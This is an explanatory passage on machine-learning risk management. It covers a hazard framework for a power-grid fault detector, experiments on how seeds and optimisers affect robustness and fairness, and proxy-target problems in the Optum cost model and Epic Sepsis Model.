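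Fitzgerald, Tuccillo and colleagues (2025), in *New Revealing of High-Impedance Fault Testing on Normally Loaded Distribution Feeders*, staged 22 high-impedance faults on working power lines. In most of their tests with freshly cut branches, the current took 10 to 20 minutes to reach the level at which the test equipment cut it off. Making the ordinary protection more sensitive would not solve this, because it could then also cut the power when nothing was wrong.

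The detector is a deep (many-layered) neural network. It reads voltage and current over time and outputs "fault" or "no fault". If it reports a fault, a person decides what to do.

Siemens also developed a detector of this kind with the Norwegian grid company Glitre Nett. Ripegutu (2024), in *AGI*, reports that the pilot collected about 400 recordings of faults on the live grid and detected high-impedance faults with 95 per cent probability. Schnitzer and colleagues don't name the project behind their case, so theirs may be a different detector. The Norwegian results still help in judging what the hazard assessment would have to address in practice.

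### Identify, assess and treat

The framework has three steps, which the team repeats at every life cycle stage. To identify hazards, the team takes the hazards tagged with the current stage and removes any that don't apply, with a written reason for each. To assess a hazard, it chooses a measurement and a limit, or some other test if measurement is impossible. To treat a hazard that fails, it applies a remedy and assesses the hazard again. The team stops when every hazard passes or when it concludes that some can't. If some can't pass, it has to warn the developer and add other safeguards. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, a draft European standard has a similar sequence and adds monitoring of whether the controls work.

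The case applies these steps to four hazards. The first step rules out discriminatory data bias because the detector learns only from voltage and current, which contain nothing about anyone's sex or skin colour. The team therefore has nothing to measure or treat. The development record should include the evidence for this, which is a description of the data and a short argument.

Ruling out discriminatory bias seems right, with one reservation. Ripegutu found that the risk of these faults is highest on older overhead lines with poor earthing. If most training recordings came from newer lines, people living near the old ones would get worse protection, even though the data contain no information about them. The list covers this problem under unrepresentative data, so the team can safely rule out discriminatory bias only if it takes that entry seriously.

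Lack of robustness needs all three steps. Schnitzer and colleagues set deliberate attacks aside because feeding false signals into the system would take an attacker extreme effort. The reason for that exclusion belongs in the environment description, since it depends on who can get at the equipment. Noisy measurements are a real concern, so data scientists and grid experts create a second test set with simulated disturbances. The detector passes if

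P(original) − P(disturbed) ≤ δ

where P is its performance on each set and δ is the largest drop the team will tolerate.

Suppose δ is 5 and the detector finds 95 of 100 faults in the original recordings but 85 in the disturbed ones. It fails because the drop of 10 exceeds δ. After the developers retrain it with disturbed examples, it finds 91 and 88. The drop of 3 is acceptable, but the detector now misses four more faults in the original recordings than it did before. Schnitzer and colleagues warn about this trade-off and require a new check of overall performance after retraining. That check is necessary because a detector that found only 50 faults in each set would also satisfy the formula. The development record should contain both test sets, the value of δ, and the scores before and after retraining.

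The simulated disturbances also have to resemble real ones. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) finds that most studies of machine learning for fault detection rely on simulated data. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that some detection methods depend on a fallen wire bouncing and producing a varying arc, but in their field tests wires sometimes didn't bounce at all. Using simulated disturbances to address poor robustness can therefore introduce another hazard on the list, problems with synthetic data.

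Too little transparency to users is a hazard here because the neural network doesn't explain its alarms, and users may respond to one by shutting down part of the grid. Schnitzer and colleagues don't think a number can express how much transparency is enough. They instead assess what the users, who are grid experts, need to know. The remedy is a dashboard that reports each alarm and the data behind it. The users' knowledge belongs in the environment description, and the dashboard belongs in the architecture description as a safeguard.

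This is the least convincing of the four. According to the paper, experts struggle to identify these faults, so an expert looking at the same voltage and current data the network uses may be unable to tell a true alarm from a false one. Ripegutu also says the Norwegian detector needs more testing to eliminate false alarms. A trial in which operators had to tell true alarms from false ones would be better evidence.

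Data drift is relevant because grids differ in size and climate and change over the years. If the company installs the detector in a new place, developers can retrain it on data from there. To catch unforeseen changes, the software compares recent data with the training data at fixed intervals, and a large difference leads to countermeasures such as retraining. The architecture description should cover this check, including its interval and alarm limit, neither of which the paper specifies. Each retraining goes into the development record.

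Ripegutu's pilot gives some reason for optimism, since its detector also worked in parts of the grid it had not trained on. But the pilot also found that replacing overhead lines with underground cable can make high-impedance faults worse, which surprised the grid company. A routine building project could therefore change the signals the detector receives, a source of change that the hazard paper doesn't mention. Because most recordings contain no fault, a check on recent data could miss a change in what the faults look like.

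### The written rationale as a safeguard

The case study skips "poor model design choices", a hazard that covers decisions such as the type of model and its hyperparameters. This is unfortunate, because the transparency problem came from the choice of a deep neural network. A test score can't show whether such a decision was good, because it only measures how the chosen model did on one test. It doesn't show how other models would have done, or whether a slightly less accurate model that operators could follow would have been safer. Developers should train a few alternatives and compare them, but someone still has to explain why those alternatives and that test were the right ones.

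Schnitzer and colleagues therefore ask developers to write down their reasons and a second person to check them. In their later study of a driverless train, they turn this into a pass-or-fail requirement that at least n independent experts approve the rationale, with n depending on how much is at stake. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) also requires developers to record why they chose a type of model. Its example is medical prognosis, where decision trees may suit simple data better than neural networks because doctors can understand the basis for a decision.

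This makes the development record itself a safeguard. A design choice can't be reviewed unless someone writes down the rationale, whereas losing robustness results doesn't make the detector less robust. A completed Modeling Diagram would not be enough, since it leaves out the reasons.

This safeguard is fairly weak, though. Developers can invent good reasons afterwards for something they did out of habit, and a busy reviewer may approve them without much thought. Writing and dating the rationale before the final test would help, and so would listing the rejected options. Even an approved rationale doesn't show how likely the system is to hurt someone. In the train study, Schnitzer and colleagues concede that none of the evidence their method collects shows this.

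### How far the trial goes

Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the framework's use, rather than running it alongside a real development project, by interviewing the lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling about four hours. They give no measurements of performance loss and no acceptance limits. To show the remedy for a failed robustness test, they assume that the detector fails it. Their conclusion that the case showed the framework's effectiveness goes too far. The case does show that someone who knows a system well can work through several entries in an afternoon and produce a list of tests to run.

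Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the list also leans towards deep neural networks, because they compiled it around the grid detector. It suits models that classify signals or images but has no entry for a badly chosen reward signal or a chatbot that invents facts. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) offers a separate catalogue for general-purpose AI. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) draws 40 risk sources from the AI Act but leaves a comparison with the original 24 to future work.

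## Experiments on model type, optimiser and random seed

The list of 24 hazards includes poor model design choices, but the grid case doesn't test any such choice. Other researchers have tested them by training models on the same data and changing one choice at a time. Their results matter most when the models have the same test score, because a developer who looks only at the score would treat those models as interchangeable.

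The random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, is the least noticeable choice. It determines the parameters' starting values and the order in which training uses the examples. Few people think of the seed as a design choice because nobody has a reason to prefer seed 17 to seed 18.

### Same score, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on data like the training data. Misleading training data is a simpler explanation for many failures in use. One skin-cancer model relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, and any model with the best possible score on those photographs would have used the ink too. Misleading data would make models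 trained in the same way fail in the same way, so it cannot explain failures that differ between them.

The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They then tested all 50 models on the ordinary test photographs and on badly corrupted copies of them.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across models |
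|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical model's accuracy lies from the average, was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs also did little to predict its accuracy under a given corruption. The same was true of a larger classifier pretrained on far more photographs. Still, the seed changed accuracy by only two or three points, while pixelation itself lowered the average model's accuracy by 56.

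The medical experiment used a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a kind of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of the model by fine-tuning one pretrained network, or training it further, on retinal photographs. The versions differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the researchers kept a fifth type for testing.

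The ten models' scores varied more on the 287 test images from the new camera than on the 3,712 in the standard test set. Scores vary more by chance on smaller samples, but a statistical test indicated that this was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared two of the models' risk estimates with how often the disease was really present. The two models' results were nearly identical on the familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera could therefore get a better or worse model depending on the random seed. However, the experiment covered only ten models and didn't measure outcomes for patients.

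The seed can also affect how a model treats different groups. In a third experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. The researchers then measured how closely each version's choices followed the real share of women in each occupation, which should not have affected the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Versions that shared a pretraining seed tended to resemble each other, so an integrator who fine-tunes a bought-in model inherits some of the effects of a seed somebody else picked.

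A prize-winning 2023 paper by Ganesh, Chang and colleagues confirmed the effect on fairness. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, retraining a model with a different random seed can change its bias dramatically, and the order of the training data is a critical factor.

### How two optimisers reach different answers

A model with two parameters is enough to show how the optimiser can matter. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and there is one training example, with input (2, 1) and target 1. The loss is half the squared error:

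L = ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

The loss is zero for every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the training data alone do not determine which pair the model learns. Both weights start at zero.

Gradient descent, the simple optimiser from the apple plant, moves each weight in proportion to its slope. The slope is the error times that weight's input, so w₁ always moves twice as far as w₂. With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes the weights to (0.2, 0.1) and the second to (0.3, 0.15). Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights settle at (0.4, 0.2).

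Sign-based descent uses the direction of each slope but not its size, so both weights move the same distance. After ten steps of 1/30, they reach (1/3, 1/3), where the loss is also zero.

Now suppose one of the features vanishes in use, perhaps because a sensor fails, and the right answer is still 1.

| Input in use | Gradient descent predicts | Sign-based descent predicts |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), as in training | 1 | 1 |
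| (2, 0), second feature missing | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| (0, 1), first feature missing | 0.2 | 0.33 |

Gradient descent gives the better model if the second feature vanishes and the worse one if the first does, so neither optimiser is safer in general. Choosing between them requires knowing which sensor is more likely to fail, and the environment description should include that information.

The starting values can matter even more. If the weights start at (0, 1), the loss is already zero and neither optimiser changes them. That model predicts 0 when the second feature drops to 0.

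Better data can make the choice of optimiser irrelevant. If the developers add a second training example, with input (2, 0) and target 1, only the weights (0.5, 0) give zero loss, so every optimiser that reaches zero loss returns the same model. The optimiser can affect the result only when more than one set of weights fits the data equally well, as many sets usually do in a neural network with millions of parameters.

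Real optimisers are more complicated, but the example isn't far-fetched. Adam, one of the most widely used, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent slopes, which evens out the steps. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) treats Adam as a powerful variant of sign-based descent.

### Optimisers and group fairness

If some parameters matter mainly for a small group of people, those parameters will tend to have small slopes because few training examples affect them. An optimiser that evens out step sizes across parameters could then help that group. *Some Optimizers are More Equal* (2025) gives this idea some mathematical support. It compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from small random batches of examples, with adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp. In a simplified model of training, RMSProp is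 more likely than SGD to reach a fair solution, particularly when one group heavily outnumbers the other. In the paper's experiments, the adaptive optimisers were mostly fairer than SGD at similar accuracy.

Whether Adam or SGD produces the smaller performance gap between groups seems to depend on the dataset. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned image classifiers on seven datasets and measured the gap in performance between two groups. The average gap was smaller with Adam than with SGD on five of the seven. But on CelebA, the largest dataset, where the task is to predict whether a celebrity has wavy hair, the gap between men and women was 6.8 points with SGD and 7.9 with Adam. Repeated runs with the same optimiser varied by only about 0.3 points, so that difference is probably real.

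The differences between optimisers are harder to trust on HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 skin-lesion images. The average gaps for four optimisers lay within 1.9 points of each other, while repeated runs of a single optimiser had standard deviations of 1.1 to 3.2 points. A developer who trained one model with each optimiser and kept the fairest would therefore be choosing mostly by chance.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the optimiser deserves more tuning effort than the batch size (how many examples each step uses) or the depth of the network. Across seven datasets and five measures, changing the optimiser produced the largest spread in 23 of 35 comparisons. Their tuning advice is reasonable, but the result is weaker evidence that the optimiser itself causes unfairness, because the spreads include noise between runs.

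### Optimisers and forgetting

Developers often train a finished model further on new data, which may make it worse at what it could do before. Researchers call this forgetting. If developers retrain the power-grid fault detector for a new place, testing it only there wouldn't show whether it had become worse on the old grid.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and too little by the kind of model they produce. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, first on 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. The network trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair. The network trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changing one parameter affects the gradients of others, still recognised some earlier digits. Lowering Adam's learning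 rate (its step size) didn't remove the difference. The researchers describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution, which seems fair for networks this small.

Larger experiments have since compared AdamW, a variant of Adam, with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a single matrix. Liu and colleagues pretrained a small language model, GPT-2, with each optimiser and then fine-tuned both versions on mathematics, coding and following instructions. For a given level of skill at the new task, the model lost less of its earlier ability when fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. They got a similar result with the larger Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, but they had no suitable model of that size pretrained with Muon to test.

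*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) measured the effect in small language models pretrained with AdamW. At equal loss on the new data, fine-tuning with Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as fine-tuning with AdamW in one model and 2.1 times as much in another. The new data also mattered a lot. Fine-tuning on code or mathematics generally caused the most forgetting, and music the least.

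It would be easy to conclude that developers should never switch optimisers. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, tested that advice on language models with 1.2 billion parameters. They mixed AdamW and Muon in seven different proportions during pretraining and again during fine-tuning, which gave 49 combinations, and ran each fine-tuning three times. To separate the effect of a mismatch from the effects of the two optimisers themselves, they split each combination's score into four parts:

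score = overall average + pretraining effect + fine-tuning effect + interaction

If matching helped, the interaction would be positive for matched pairs, but it was small and followed no consistent pattern. Where the optimiser stayed the same throughout, it ranged from −0.6 to +0.3 points on an average of six benchmarks, which is about the size of the noise between seeds. Matching did reduce forgetting of the pretraining data, as Liu and colleagues had found, but it did not improve the benchmark scores. When the researchers continued pretraining on the original kind of data, an apparent disadvantage of switching disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each combination.

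One of their other results is harder to square with the conclusion. They repeated the four unmixed combinations with eight times as much pretraining data:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, standard data | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, standard data | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, eight times the data | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, eight times the data | 24.7 | 27.6 |

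With the larger amount of data, fine-tuning with Muon added 2.9 points to the model pretrained with Muon and nothing to the one pretrained with AdamW. This looks like a benefit from using the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning, but the repeated runs varied only the fine-tuning seed, so it could also be a peculiarity of one pretrained model. The extra data raised the score in every combination by between 4.7 and 8.8 points, more than any change of fine-tuning optimiser did.

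### Model types under distribution shift

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compares two very different model types on tables of numbers. XGBoost builds gradient-boosted decision trees like those in Larsen and Moghaddam's route planner, while TabPFN v2 is a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. The comparison uses nine datasets in which the test data differ from the training data. In some, the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift), and in others the relationship between the inputs and the right answer has changed (concept shift).

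XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both kinds of shift, and its lead was larger under concept shift. So a newer model type isn't necessarily more robust. This result doesn't establish that trees are safer than neural networks, however. TabPFN v2 is only one neural network, and the researchers had to cut the larger datasets to 50,000 examples partly because it couldn't handle more.

Rankings can also reverse as conditions get worse. On one dataset in *TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark for models whose input features change in use, one of 24 models scored a perfect 1.00 when a sixth of the features had shifted and 0.25 when all of them had. Another scored 0.83 and 0.84 under the same conditions. A developer who tested only mild changes would have picked the first.

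The effects of smaller differences in model type can be hard to tell apart from those of the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using records from 703,782 patients at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three variants of recurrent neural network, a type that processes events in order, with five seeds each. The 15 models scored similarly on the standard test, from 34.6 to 36.6 on a scale where higher scores mean finding true cases with fewer false alarms.

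The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Neither change alters how ill a patient is, at least roughly, but clinicians order tests at different times and in different combinations for patients who worry them. These changes made the models' scores worse and more spread out, by an amount that depended on both the network variant and the seed. When two models differed only in their seed, most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or moments than those that flipped in the other.

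The models had learned to rely partly on hospital routine, which may differ at another hospital. This reliance wasn't necessary for a good score. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the training data in a preliminary experiment, the resulting model scored just as well on the standard test.

### Which choices matter most

Tan and colleagues varied many choices on the same CelebA task, so the effects are easier to compare than those measured on different tasks. Their baseline is an 18-layer network trained with SGD.

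| What changed | Range of the average gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| Batch size (32 to 1,024) | 6.7 to 7.0 points |
| Network depth (18 to 101 layers) | 6.8 to 7.2 points |
| Optimiser (four kinds) | 6.8 to 7.9 points |
| Bias-reduction method (12 kinds) | 5.9 to 8.9 points |
| Large pretrained model, used without training on the task (eight models) | 4.5 to 20.8 points |

The optimiser matters more here than batch size or depth, but much less than the choice of pretrained model. The last row overstates the effect of model type alone, since the pretrained models also differ in their training data and training methods. The worst of them was right only 45 per cent of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would have ruled it out. Such a test is more likely to miss the smaller effects of seeds and optimisers.

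Changing the data didn't reliably close the gap either. Tan and colleagues recommend random augmentation, which varies the training images by rotating, shifting or otherwise altering them. It improved overall performance on all seven datasets, and it helped or didn't hurt the worse-off group. But the better-off group often gained more, and the gap shrank on only two datasets. Whether that counts as fairer depends on which measure people care about, so a development record should report each group's score as well as the gap.

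None of these experiments changes the training target or the reward signal, which define what counts as a good result in the first place.

### What the development record should keep

The optimiser's name isn't much use without its settings. In part of Zhao and colleagues' study, the apparent disadvantage of switching optimisers disappeared when they tuned the learning rate. The learning rate also mattered in Liu and colleagues' study of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Earlier work had found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues could reproduce that result when they looked at only one learning rate for each method, but full fine-tuning did better when they compared a range of rates.

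For each released model, the record should therefore give exact values for all the hyperparameters in the Modeling Diagram, including any schedule for changing the learning rate. It should also include:

- the order in which training used the data
- the exact pretrained model, if there was one, and what the developers know about its training
- the seeds, software versions and rule for stopping
- the number of training runs, their results and the reason for releasing this one

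The seed is on the list so that somebody can repeat the run. Unlike the choice of loss function, it has no rationale to review. The results of rejected runs are more informative than the seed itself, because they show how much the model's behaviour depends on chance. They also help an assessor judge whether a small fairness gap is typical of the method or the best of forty attempts. If developers pick the run with the smallest gap, they need to check it on fresh data, for the same reason that they need an untouched test set.

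Developers should keep the standard test score in the record and add stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: reporting results separately for each group, testing on data from changed conditions, and changing one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For the driverless vehicle's person detector, these could be a separate score for wheelchair users, a test on photographs from a replacement camera, and a test on pairs of images that differ only in the colour of someone's coat. The environment description should supply the conditions to test, because a general benchmark may not include the camera that the vehicle will use.

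Passing one stress test is poor evidence of passing another. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found mostly weak correlations between results on different stress tests. After any retraining, developers should also repeat the old tests, in case the model now fails some it used to pass.

Developers should run the important stress tests on several models that differ only in their random seeds, and report the spread of results as well as the released model's result. If the spread is wide, each new version needs the full set of tests even when the training recipe is unchanged, because a good result for one model may not hold for another trained the same way.

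Five or ten training runs are cheap for an apple sorter but far too expensive for a large language model. Developers of large models can vary the seed in fine-tuning only, as in the retinal experiment, but this doesn't measure variation from pretraining. An integrator usually can't do even that with a bought-in model, but it can still stress-test the version it received, because this requires access only to the finished model.

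## Two hospital prediction models: the training target and the evaluation

The experiments on optimisers and random seeds kept the training target fixed. The target is what a model learns to predict, such as the inspectors' "bruised" or "sound" labels at the apple plant. Hospital records have no column for how ill a patient is, so developers of medical models have to choose something they can count. Two widely used American models show how important that choice is. One predicted how much patients would cost. The other predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but its target was largely sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

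### A ranking of need that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give their sickest patients extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to rank patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Its inputs are the patient's age, sex and a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Its target is the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

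Suppose developers train such a model by minimising squared error, a common choice for predicting amounts. Patients whose records look identical to the model all get the same prediction, c. If x is their shared record and C is what each of them goes on to cost, their average loss is

E[(C − c)² | x] = Var(C | x) + (E[C | x] − c)²

E means the average and Var means the variance, which measures how widely costs spread around their average. The formula does not include need. Changing c does not change the variance, so the loss is smallest when c equals E[C | x], the average cost of patients with that record.

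Two invented patients, Ruth and Carol, each have four chronic conditions. Proper treatment would cost $3,000 a year per condition, or $12,000 in all. Ruth lives near a clinic and gets all of this care. Carol works two jobs, has no car and gets 60 per cent of it, which costs $7,200. If their claims reflect this pattern and it continues, the model will predict about $12,000 for Ruth and $7,200 for Carol, and both predictions will be accurate. A programme that takes everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000 would admit Ruth but not Carol, who would need six conditions to qualify.

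Training would also penalise the model for scoring Carol by her need. Suppose three patients have records like Carol's and go on to cost $4,000, $6,000 and $11,600. Predicting their average, $7,200, gives a mean squared error of about 10 million. Predicting $12,000, the cost of the care they need, gives about 33 million. More data or a better optimiser would only bring the model's prediction closer to $7,200.

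### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer's group compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who could consider enrolling them. The researchers had the patients' scores, later costs and medical records, so they could check the score against both spending and health.

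| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because they cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, to discrimination, and to lower trust in the health system. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't remove the bias, since the spending data already contained the difference. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validation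 would have approved this model, because cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it well.

To estimate how the gap in health affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a ranking without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. However, the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict.

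A second experiment gives a better idea of what a different target could achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way on the same hospital's data, each with a different target, and examined the top 3 per cent of patients each model selected.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
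| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the training target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group also accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme exists partly to save money. The researchers accept that cost was a reasonable target for that reason. Avoidable cost looks like a sensible compromise, since these programmes mostly work by preventing emergencies, but choosing among the three targets requires knowing exactly what the programme is for.

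The doctors' review, which was meant to add human judgement, corrected little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

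### The developer's reply

The paper doesn't name the developer, but Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, responded publicly. According to Healthcare Finance News, Optum welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called both the researchers' conclusions and the hospital's use of the model misleading. Optum also said that the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide selection and that the doctor's expertise was the most important, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

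Optum's point about use is fair, because using a cost model for an insurer's budget does no obvious harm. But according to the paper, the algorithm's stated goal is to predict complex health needs, and the enrolment figures are poor evidence that doctors correct for the wrong training target.

The developer also repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The developer and the researchers then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84 per cent reduction. The researchers hoped to include such changes in a future version, but the 84 per cent figure comes from this trial, so it isn't evidence about what hospitals later received.

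A development record could have exposed the mismatch before release by listing the target (total cost next year) beside the purpose (finding people with complex health needs). *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes almost exactly this check, which is whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. The record wouldn't have shown how large the problem was, but the developer could have measured that with its own data, as it later did. Milliman (2020), another vendor, applied the same definition of bias to two of its own risk models and reported no indication of bias. Although Milliman was testing its own product, its evaluation shows that developers can run the check without waiting for outside researchers.

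Some facts were available only at the hospital. Its percentile cut-offs determined what a low score meant for a patient, and only its enrolment records could show whether doctors corrected the ranking. Its laboratory results also showed how severe patients' illnesses were. At the same score, Black patients had worse-controlled diabetes and higher blood pressure, differences that a count of diagnoses would not show.

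### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the stay. The first version was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the apple model, with more inputs. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed it with data from 405,000 patient encounters.

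Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* compares that figure with Epic's. The NHLBI, a US government health institute that helped fund the study, gives counts in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* that allow a rough reconstruction of how the alerts were distributed.

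| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | about 6,080 | about 29,820 | 35,903 |
| Total | about 6,920 | about 31,530 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while producing alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalisations. About 12 per cent of those alerts were correct, so staff had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

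### Why most alerts were wrong

Prevalence, sensitivity and specificity determine the share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV). Prevalence is the share of patients who have sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't.

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

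At Michigan, prevalence was 6.6 per cent, sensitivity 33 per cent and specificity about 83 per cent:

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.022 / 0.181 = 12%

There were 14 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced far more false alerts than correct ones. Even if the model had caught every case with the same specificity, 71 per cent of its alerts would still have been false. For half the alerts to be correct at the original sensitivity, specificity would have had to rise from 83 to almost 98 per cent.

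Prevalence varies between hospitals, so a developer cannot expect one PPV in a development record to hold everywhere. On a ward where 20 per cent of patients had sepsis, 33 per cent of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

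The study used a threshold score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The right threshold depends on who receives the alert, but raising it would have added to the two-thirds of cases the model already missed. AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, so a different setting couldn't have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76. The 183 patients are 7 per cent of the sepsis cases, and Jercich reports that the researchers used the same percentage to argue that the model rarely found cases clinicians had missed. Both descriptions are accurate, and the model produced about 38 alerts for each extra patient it found.

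### What counted as sepsis, and when

Much of the gap between Epic's evaluation and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. In effect, Epic had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Epic used billing codes as a proxy for illness, much as Optum's model used spending, and a case that no clinician recognised could be missing from both the training target and the evaluation.

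The definition of sepsis can greatly change how good a model appears. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another test of Epic's first version, in which sepsis was defined by billing codes and the AUC was 0.83. That test took place elsewhere, so the definition may not explain the whole difference from 0.63.

The timing of the inputs also matters because the first version used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score above the alert threshold at three, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at four. A standard evaluation counts this as a correct prediction made an hour early, although the doctor had been treating the patient since two. Researchers use the term label leakage when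 the inputs contain information about the outcome being predicted, as they do here.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by testing the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time with an earlier cut-off for the scores they counted.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
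|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
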